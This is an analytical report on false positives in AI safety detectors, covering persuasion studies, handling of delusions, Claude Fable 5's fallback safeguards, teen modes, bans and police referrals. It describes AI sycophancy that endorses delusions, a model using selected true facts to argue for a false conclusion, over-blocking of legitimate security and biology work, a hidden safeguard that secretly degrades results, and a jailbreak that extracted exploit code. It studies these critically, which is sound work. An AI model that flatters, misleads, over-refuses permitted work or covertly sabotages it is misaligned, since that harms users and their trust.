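For most of these models, correcting people would do net harm if fewer than about half of the flags were right. The truth had a small advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

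User feedback would be a poor way to detect wrong corrections. In the first two experiments, participants thought the model arguing for the conspiracy was less adversarial and gave stronger arguments and more new information than the model arguing against it. In the first experiment, it also increased their trust in AI more. People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction.

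Instructing the model to argue accurately cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by more than half and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. In 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often started to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. A model that acts on a classifier's flag might sometimes discover in the same way that the flag is wrong, if given the same instruction. But when the model in the study did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, partly because it selected true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

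GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, went further without any such instruction. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in it fell by an average of 14 points. This resistance is valuable, but it depends on the model having accurate information. Models have that information about the Moon landings, but a model with no information about a recent scandal could argue against someone who is right about it.

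Costello and colleagues also tested whether a correction could undo the false persuasion. Participants first learned that the AI might have given them false information. A new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the original instructions, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the persuasion. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level.

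The damage was therefore reversible, at least when the correction followed immediately. But the correcting model had information showing that the first model had misled the person, and how. After a wrong flag, the company and the user may both be unaware of the mistake. Even in this study, automated fact-checks rated 2% of the chosen theories as true, so about one in 50 people assigned to hear arguments against their theory may have had a true one.

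### Persuading people or only discussing the subject

A developer might try to avoid this harm by telling the model to discuss the belief without taking sides. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) compared this approach with correcting the belief. Working adults in the United States rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100, without being told that they were misconceptions. GPT-4o then discussed with each person the misconception they had agreed with most.

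The comparison included 721 people after exclusions. Some talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and others to a model that was only supposed to discuss their belief. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, and a fourth defined financial terms as an unrelated task. Ross and colleagues counted people as entrenched if they moved at least five points further towards their original view.

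| | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task | Share entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to persuade | −49.1 points | Similar to the unrelated task |
| Model told only to discuss | No significant change | 27.6% |
| Writing down reasons | No significant change | About 20% |
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |

In a separate experiment, the effect of persuasion was still present ten days later. Discussion had no effect on average, but it left more people surer of a mistake than not talking to the model did.

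The gap may be smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, the researchers removed people who strayed from the subject from the persuasion group but not from the discussion group, and kept 76% of the persuasion group compared with 99% of the discussion group. Those removed may have included some of the people who were hardest to persuade. Second, GPT-4o gave uncertain answers about the same misconceptions. When the researchers asked it about them several times, its average answer agreed with some of them. The model may therefore have endorsed the mistakes of some people in the discussion group. A more accurate model might correct more errors in an ordinary discussion, without being told to persuade.

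Everyone in the experiment was mistaken, so it measured the benefit of a correct flag but did not directly measure the harm of a false one. Suppose a detector flags 100 people and a persuasive model moves each by 49 points, whether or not they were mistaken. If 80 were mistaken, the average change is about 29 points towards the truth. If only 30 were mistaken, it is about 20 points away from the truth. Discussion instead of persuasion would leave both averages near zero.

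Whether the model discusses the subject or persuades also affects who is harmed. When it only discusses the subject, some mistaken people become more entrenched, but people who were already right lose nothing by becoming surer. When it persuades, mistaken people benefit, but people flagged by mistake lose a true belief. In the first of Ross and colleagues' experiments, people with less financial knowledge changed their minds more and found the chatbot more credible. They have the most to gain from being corrected when they are wrong, but are probably also the least able to tell when a correction is wrong.

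Neutral discussion is a sensible default when flags are often wrong, but it would serve people poorly if they are about to lose their savings because of a misunderstanding. Persuasion limited to accurate arguments seems better than either extreme, at least for public facts that the model knows well, though it helps little with private facts.

### Delusions that turn out to be true

Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's attorney general John Mitchell, repeatedly reported corruption in the White House. Mental health practitioners took her claims for delusions until the Watergate investigation proved her right. The psychologist Brendan Maher later coined the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for misdiagnosing a true but improbable belief as a delusion.

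Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2003), in *Beliefs About Delusions*, explain why this happens. Psychiatrists distinguish bizarre delusions, which are impossible, from non-bizarre ones, which are improbable, such as the belief that a spouse is unfaithful or that someone is following or poisoning the patient. A clinician would have to investigate a non-bizarre belief to know that it is false, and rarely has the time or the means. The bizarre category is not clear-cut either. Psychiatrists often disagree about which beliefs belong in it, and in a 1998 British survey, 41% of people believed in communication with the dead.

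*When Delusion Becomes Reality* (Parsapoor and Sayyah, 2026) describes a case from Iran. A 42-year-old woman was certain that her husband was having an affair, which he consistently denied. Over six years, several psychiatrists treated her for delusional jealousy with three antipsychotic drugs, none of which changed her mind. They then tried electroconvulsive therapy. After the first session, her husband confessed to a relationship of more than five years and a secret second marriage, and demanded that the psychiatrist keep this from her.

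Her doctors had treated her certainty as a symptom, so they took her refusal to give up a true belief as further evidence of illness. A classifier's label can distort an acting model's later judgements in the same way. The model is also less able to investigate than the doctors were, because it can't interview the husband, although in this case interviewing him made the mistake worse.

Parsapoor and Sayyah point out that a belief can be true and still delusional if the person reached it by reading far too much into minor clues, as this woman may have done with small expenses and changes in her husband's routine. The acting model could therefore be wrong to tell someone that their belief is false, even if the detector correctly flagged their reasoning as disturbed.

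### What a chatbot should say about a possible delusion

In the *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI tells its models to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs. Clinicians similarly try to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the delusion. They question the delusion only cautiously, because a direct challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship.

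The case for the guidance is strong because chatbots have often made the opposite mistake. In 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (Landymore, *Delusional Thinking*). *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a man named Torres, with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The paper's mathematical model shows that constant agreement can lead a user into delusion even if they update their beliefs perfectly rationally. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that other documented cases also involve people with no psychiatric history, so a company can't protect everyone at risk by looking for a known diagnosis.

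*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations. The simulated users showed the same growing distress, with or without a delusion, and another model graded the replies. When the user had a delusion, Llama-3.3-70B endorsed it to some degree in 41% of its replies, and three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. Some models were also less likely to direct users with a delusion to help than users without one, by a factor of up to 4.5. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B treated self-harm as dangerous when a distressed user without a delusion disclosed it, but described the same behaviour as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose.

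Prompting models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve this. A delusion check helped when paired with guidance on how to respond, but it was unreliable on the models that needed it most. Without any such check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies. A separate delusion flag helps models like these less, so its false positives are harder to justify.

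The guidance in the *Model Spec* also does less harm than a correction when the belief is true. A chatbot that followed it with Martha Mitchell would not have confirmed crimes it could not verify, but it would not have told her that she was imagining them either. OpenAI's sample reply to the user who feared aircraft goes further and flatly denies that they can steal thoughts, which is reasonable because nothing can. The reply is more careful about the aircraft themselves, where the wording is that they "may still feel unusual or unexplained". This difference in treatment is close to the psychiatric distinction between bizarre and non-bizarre beliefs.

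The same reply attributes the feeling of being targeted to stress, and suggests breathing exercises and seeing a mental health professional. Someone with a real stalker would instead need advice about gathering evidence and going to the police. Such users may not be rare among those flagged, because at the 6% precision calculated earlier for signs of psychosis or mania, some of the many people flagged by mistake would presumably be describing real affairs, surveillance or workplace harassment.

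Refusing to take a position also has drawbacks. Lakeman (2003), in *Responding to disturbing beliefs*, criticises the old advice to neither argue with a delusion nor reinforce it, because it leaves clinicians with little idea of what to do. If they change the subject or ignore the belief, the patient may feel unheard. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations were desirable, so even a perfect detector would not determine what the chatbot should say.

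When someone makes a claim about their private life that could be true, a chatbot can often help without deciding whether it is. A woman who can't sleep because she suspects her husband is lying to her needs support whether or not she is right. Support alone is not enough when someone is about to act on the belief. If a user plans to stop taking insulin because they think the pharmacist has poisoned it, the chatbot should clearly warn them that stopping could kill them and urge them to get a replacement supply immediately. This is good advice even if the pharmacist did tamper with it.

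## Refusals, switches to a weaker model and restricted modes

Claude Fable 5 is the best case for studying refusals and fallbacks because Anthropic released it in June 2026 with very broad detectors and then changed them several times in three months.

### The launch

Anthropic released one model in two versions on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to everyone, with detectors for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. When a detector flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry.

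Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. An average this low can still include a few people who are affected very often. Suppose 4% of sessions come from people who work in biology or computer security, and every one of those sessions has a fallback. If everyone else has a fallback in 1% of sessions, the overall rate is 4.96%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure even though the specialists never complete a session with the model they chose. The real distribution was probably less extreme, but a rate for each profession would be far more informative than a rate for all users.

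Counting sessions also gives a fallback at the first message the same weight as one after three hours of work, although the later one does more harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

### The case for a wide safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its detectors to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

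The main reason is the possibility of a catastrophe. Anthropic judged in the system card for Mythos 5, the technical report released with the model, that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Intent is also hard to judge in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than specialised protein models. That skill is needed for gene therapy, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

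Suppose one session in 100,000 came from a person planning serious harm, and the detectors caught every such session. If 5% of all sessions triggered a fallback, about one fallback in 5,000 would be correct. By the break-even rule, the margin would be worthwhile only if catching one such person did more good than 5,000 needless fallbacks did harm. That is plausible if the fallback really prevents a biological weapon.

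A wide margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the detector blocks a broad band of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, a narrow jailbreak is likely to unlock only requests in that harmless band.

Anthropic also argues that the margin let everyone else have the model sooner. This argument has some merit, because a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 would also have been using Opus 4.8 if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. The fallback therefore did the biologist little harm beyond some wasted time compared with no release, but much more compared with a release with a more precise detector. This means the argument gets weaker as time passes and a better detector becomes possible. The first big improvement in biology came about eight weeks after launch, which fits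 the company's estimate of the delay.

### Harmless requests that triggered a fallback

Security researchers complained almost immediately. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

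These are anecdotes from people with a reason to test the limits, and they don't establish how often such requests failed. But they do identify real mistakes by Anthropic's own standard. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its security detectors are supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware | Block |
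| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, incident response | Allow |

Suiche's request and Lee's incident response work both fall in the last row. Wrongly flagging such work can harm the owners of the system being secured as well as the person doing the work.

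The table also affects what counts as a "false positive". A penetration tester breaks into a client's network with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. If Fable blocks the tester, Anthropic counts the flag as correct, because the detector is meant to block that activity. The same is true of a virologist working on a vaccine. As with the novelist who gets a crisis banner, the detector works as intended but flags someone harmless. A company can therefore have an official false-positive rate near zero while many legitimate professionals still can't use the model.

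### More false alarms after a jailbreak

The margin grew again in July. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for all users until 1 July.

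Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. By this account, the safety margin had worked, because the jailbreak got into it but not past it. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new detector that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the detector would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

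If Anthropic's tests were right, the extra blocking prevented very little harm, since an attacker could get the same help from a model with weaker safeguards. The new detector probably did help to get the export controls lifted, which benefited every user. But programmers had to deal with wrong flags from a detector meant more to reassure a government than to stop attacks.

### The hidden safeguard

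One safeguard at launch limited Claude's help with developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing specialised chips, without notifying users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models can speed up their own development. Using Claude to build a competing model already broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the safeguard would keep Claude from helping the developers most willing to break them.

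The system would keep using Fable rather than switch to another model, but would make it less effective by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected within those organisations could be much higher. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would degrade about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would degrade about 3%.

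Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that the plan would obstruct academic research. Within two days, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Wired, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

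Hiding a safeguard can reduce the number of honest users it catches. When a fallback is visible, an attacker can see that a request failed and rephrase it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the company has to block many variations of the dangerous request, which catches more honest users. An attacker learns less from a hidden safeguard, so its trigger can be narrower.

But each wrong flag does far more damage when it is hidden. Suppose a graduate student asks Fable to help test a new training method, and the safeguard secretly makes the code worse. The student may conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it. With a visible fallback, the student would lose a few minutes and could use another model. A visible safeguard that wrongly flagged three times as many people would still do less total harm, because losing weeks of work is much more than three times as bad as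 losing a few minutes.

Secrecy also prevents the company from learning about its mistakes. Palmiotti, Suiche and Lee could complain because they saw what had happened. Users can't report a flag that is hidden from them, and users who weren't flagged have to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Hiding a safeguard might still be justified if a single miss could be catastrophic and visible versions had repeatedly failed. That is hard to argue for AI development, because Anthropic used visible fallbacks for biology, the subject where it most feared a catastrophe.

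### The August and September revisions

To improve the biology detector, Anthropic staff spent several weeks rewriting the detector's "constitution", the written rules for what it should block. They described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used the new rules to generate training data, retrained the detector, and checked that it would still generally flag harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

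This produced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks that the company measured in tests across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology mostly got through, and doctors could get more help with clinical work, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback. A patient who used to get a fallback for every health question might now get one for about one in seven, while a toxicologist might notice no change. The improvement also varies by product, because a chat app full of health questions has many more harmless fallbacks to remove than a tool used mainly by drug companies.

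Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, will see about 60% fewer security interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from new rules that allow the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

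By then the mistaken flags had become a commercial problem. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### What a fall in fallbacks can show

A detector can trigger fewer fallbacks because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because someone has raised its threshold, or because the company has decided to allow more. Only the first is an improvement in accuracy. The number can also fall because users give up on biology questions or take them to a competitor.

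The headline 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new biology detector misses more of the requests that Anthropic meant to block. Suppose the old detector caused 1,000 fallbacks, 50 of them for such requests. An 85% cut leaves 150. If those 150 still include all 50, precision has risen from 5% to 33%. If the new detector misses 20 of the 50, precision has still risen to 20%, but 40% of the requests that the old detector correctly caught now get through.

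The headline figures also changed meaning between announcements. In August, the 85% referred to biology fallbacks in general, and in September it referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September figure is better evidence of accuracy because it counts only mistakes, but it leaves out the professionals. Anthropic described the 60% in one place as a fall in false positives and in another as a fall in interventions per session. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been for source code searches that the new rules allow, two thirds of the reduction would have come from the rules rather than from a more accurate detector.

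The evidence for cybersecurity is more direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage detector. A low-compute probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a trained language model checks whatever the probe flags. The system flagged every request in a test set of harmful requests. To measure false alarms, the company took real security-related sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin.

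Taking sessions from older models was a good choice, because their users had not yet learned to avoid the subjects that set off Fable. Together, the two tests are convincing evidence that the security detector became more precise without missing more of the known kinds of attack. They are weaker evidence about new kinds, although neither the company nor its outside testers found a jailbreak of critical severity.

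The system card also reports that the underlying model, on its own, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. This suggests that most wrongful blocking came from the separate detectors. Removing them and relying on the model alone would be risky, however, because in the same tests it gave undesirable answers to plainly harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

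### How much a fallback takes away

The harm of a wrong fallback depends on how the fallback model compares with the original. That changed during the summer, even for people whose messages were flagged just as before. By August, the fallback for biology questions was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, so a biologist sent to Opus 5 by mistake may have lost very little.

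Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6% on the same test. A toxicologist whose question still went to Opus 5 now missed out on a much better model, although the detector treated the question as before. Both Fable models took the test with their safeguards on, so some of their answers may have come from an Opus model, and the unrestricted versions could be even better. A margin that was easy to justify in August therefore did more harm in September, unless the newer model was also more dangerous by a similar amount.

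### Access programmes

A company can reduce the harm to professionals without improving its detector by verifying who they are. Anthropic has two programmes for this. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. The Cyber Verification Program offers security staff certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos.

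Vetting lowers the base rate of malicious users. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask for help with virology wants to build a weapon. If a vetting programme admits half of the honest applicants and one in 200 of the malicious ones, the odds that a member is malicious are 100 times lower, about one in ten million. A flag that multiplies the odds by 90 would raise them to about 1 to 1,100 for a member of the public and about 1 to 111,000 for a member of the programme. An action that is worthwhile when a member of the public is flagged can therefore be clearly excessive when a programme member is.

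Vetting is weakest against the attackers Anthropic worries about most, because they are the best at passing a background check. A state weapons programme, for example, can employ real scientists at a real institute. If vetting admitted a quarter of malicious applicants instead of one in 200, the odds would only halve, and each attacker who got in would have a more helpful model than before. A vetted-access programme therefore still needs some monitoring of its members.

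Vetting also changes the proportion of attackers among people outside the programme. If 90% of honest virologists joined and few attackers did, that proportion would rise almost tenfold among the remaining people asking about virology. Strict blocking of the public would then be easier to defend, but it would also block students, independent researchers and anyone the programme hadn't reached. That last group was large in 2026. In June, Anthropic planned to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States.

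### Adults in a mode for teenagers

OpenAI's age prediction restricts a whole account instead of a single answer. If ChatGPT predicts that an account may belong to someone under 18, it switches the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user has entered an adult's date of birth. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says this version is more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The user can't turn these limits off while the teen protections apply. An adult flagged by mistake can verify their age to leave the restricted version.

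OpenAI publishes no error rate there or in its statement *The UK Online Safety Act*, which also describes its use of age prediction. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, a precision of 67%. This is far better than the 12% in the running example of detecting suicidal planning, even though this detector is less specific, because being under 18 is much more common than planning suicide.

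An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can also prove their age and have the restriction lifted, whereas a virologist can't prove to a chatbot that a question is innocent. A fairly inaccurate age detector is therefore acceptable as long as verification is quick and works for everyone. But adults who lack the right documents or don't want to give an AI company more personal information will have to keep using a product designed for teenagers.

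The system can also mistake minors for adults, and in the example 10,000 minors would keep the adult version. If it makes this mistake with a teenager who already has the restricted version, the extra content filter turns off and any link to a parent's controls ends.

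## Account bans, alerts to parents and reports to police

If ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can still use it while proving their age. If a company closes an account by mistake, the user loses access altogether, and an alert to a parent or the police involves people the company can't control. But if the company fails to act on a real threat, people may die.

### Where software decides and where people do

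In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles users who may be planning violence.

| Stage | Who decides | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists | A flag on a conversation or account |
| Review in context | Trained staff | Dismissal, a ban or a deeper investigation |
| Deeper investigation | Staff with structured criteria, helped by mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | A report to the police, if harm to others seems imminent and credible |
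| Response | The police | Anything from no action to an arrest |

Reviewers see the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. Software selects which conversations they read, but people decide on bans and reports. When the software doesn't flag a conversation, its decision is final because nobody reviews it. A wrong flag does some harm even if a reviewer quickly dismisses it, since a stranger has read a private conversation and the user will probably never find out.

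Alerts to parents also depend on software and staff. If they detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, OpenAI may notify a linked parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, not the conversation. This protects the teenager's privacy, but a parent who receives a false alert can't check it against what the teenager wrote.

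Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. Ending a chat is fairly mild and may interrupt someone before they become dangerous. Pausing an account is harder to justify if nobody reads the chats first, because the same mistake may have ended all of them. For example, a crime novelist could temporarily lose access because the detector misread the same plot three times.

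A mistaken ban can also trigger a false alert to parents. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. A teenager banned by mistake therefore loses the account and may also have to convince their parents that they aren't violent.

### Discord's wrongful bans

Few companies publish how many people they ban by mistake, though the chat platform Discord is a partial exception. Washenko (2026), in *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*, reported in early July that the bug may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans, an average of at least 120 a day.

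Many people know some of their friends only through Discord, so a ban can cut them off from a whole social circle. Restoring the account brings back their contacts, but they have still missed weeks with their friends, some of whom may have assumed that the banned person did something terrible.

A company can measure a detector's usual rate of false positives before launch and choose a threshold to suit it, but that doesn't help if a bug makes the system in use work differently from the one the company tested. Regular checks on randomly chosen bans can reveal a bug if it causes enough of them. If 5% of bans were wrong because of a bug, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 0.1%, the chance would be only about 10%, even though that could still be thousands of people on a very large platform.

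### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not report the number of flags or wrong referrals.

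ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so OpenAI reported roughly one in five million of them during those three months. An ordinary user is very unlikely to be reported. The total could be low because the reviewers are careful, because they miss many dangerous people, or both.

With the illustrative values used earlier for a police visit, the break-even precision was 33%, so about 67 of 200 referrals would have to be correct. If a correct visit did ten times as much good, about 10 would be enough. OpenAI believes its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it may be right, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the number of correct referrals is closer to 5 or 150.

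Even complete records of what happened after a report to police would leave some doubt about whether it was warranted. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. Overdiagnosis in cancer screening is hard to count for the same reason. Police could still record whether they found a weapon, a named target or signs of preparation, and whether they considered the report unfounded.

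The number of flags also matters because staff intrude on people when they read flagged conversations. One company might make 200 police referrals after its staff read 2,000 conversations, and another might make 200 after its staff read 200,000. The second would have intruded on 100 times as many people for the same number of referrals.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. At the third-quarter rate, the company would make more than 400 referrals in six months, over 14 times as many. This suggests that in urgent cases OpenAI contacts the authorities much more often than they contact OpenAI, which makes the accuracy of its referral process more important. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't committed to particular figures.

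### A farmer in Brazil

OpenAI supported its statement about violent plots with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil.

A BBC report, published in Ukrainian by InternetUA as *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), describes the case. For almost two months, the man sent ChatGPT messages about killing people. In one, he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son, but that the person had refused because a child was involved. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit passed the information to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June. The police believed he planned to kill his son by 20 June.

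The police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose in his house. Brenno Andrade, the head of the state's cybercrime police, said everything the platform had reported was confirmed. The man denies that he meant to harm his son. His lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime.

He spent 54 days in custody. Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) reports that the authorities released him on 13 August because of delays in the investigation. He must wear an electronic bracelet and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. As of 20 September, nobody had charged him, and the police were still examining his phone and waiting for test results.

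The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. This is a serious objection, because a violent message means something different if the user wrote it unprompted than if ChatGPT had proposed a dark story and asked what happened next. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reported that experts had questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to examine the complete context.

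Andrade's statement goes further than the known evidence. The noose suggests that the man was at risk of suicide, which police also suspected, but neither the noose nor the untested bottles show that he planned to kill his son. Still, he had apparently written that he tried to hire a killer, and police believed his son had only days to live, so they couldn't wait for laboratory results. The referral may well have been justified. The 54 days in custody are harder to defend, because the urgency ended once police had separated the man from his son and searched the house.

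### A threat written to Claude

Anthropic also reports some users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case from the autumn of 2026 in Bonita Springs, Florida. A woman allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence.

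The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary, and she apparently didn't know that Anthropic's staff could read it. People sometimes write violent things in a diary so that they don't have to say or do them, but others write down what they are about to do, and a reviewer has only the text to judge by.

The charge is for the message itself, so a conviction would show that she wrote a threat, but not necessarily that she would have carried it out. If AI companies start to publish the outcomes of their referrals, they should count cases like this separately from those in which police found preparations for an attack. Otherwise, referrals could appear to prevent much more violence than they do.

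### What OpenAI missed at Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the detector correctly flagged the future attacker's chats. According to Wilkins, staff knew about them months before the February 2026 shooting. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not alert law enforcement. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "deeply sorry" for not doing so.

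The failure therefore came after the flag, when OpenAI decided whom to tell. The ban was a poor substitute for a report because it stopped the person from using that account but informed no one who could have visited the home or looked for weapons. It may also have left OpenAI knowing less about the person, since a banned user can turn to another chatbot.

OpenAI has since broadened its published rules. In 2025, reviewers could report a user to law enforcement if they judged the user to be an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. In the April 2026 rules, OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk but describes the criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge case very probably influenced the wording, though OpenAI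 didn't mention it when it published the rules.

A rule that required all three details would produce few false alarms but miss many real attackers, who have no reason to tell a chatbot everything. The flexible rule should catch more attackers, but also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

The right reporting policy depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming, even though the decision not to report this one looks plainly wrong in hindsight. Suppose there were 1,000 such accounts and only one user was going to attack. If OpenAI reported them all, the police would visit 999 people needlessly. If a visit to the attacker had an even chance of preventing the attack, reporting everyone would be worthwhile as long as a mass shooting is more than about 2,000 times as bad as a needless visit. Most people would probably accept this trade-off if a visit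 meant two officers asking questions at the door, but far fewer would if it meant 54 days in custody. OpenAI therefore can't choose a sensible threshold for referrals without knowing how the police are likely to respond.

The decision also divided people inside the company. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article about employees who raised alarms over failures to report violence, and notes that chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report it. Families of the victims still sued OpenAI in 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). But someone who gets a needless police visit may not learn which company was responsible, so the legal pressure now favours reporting more people, much as fear of lawsuits leads some physicians to order more tests.

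### Alerts that parents did not get

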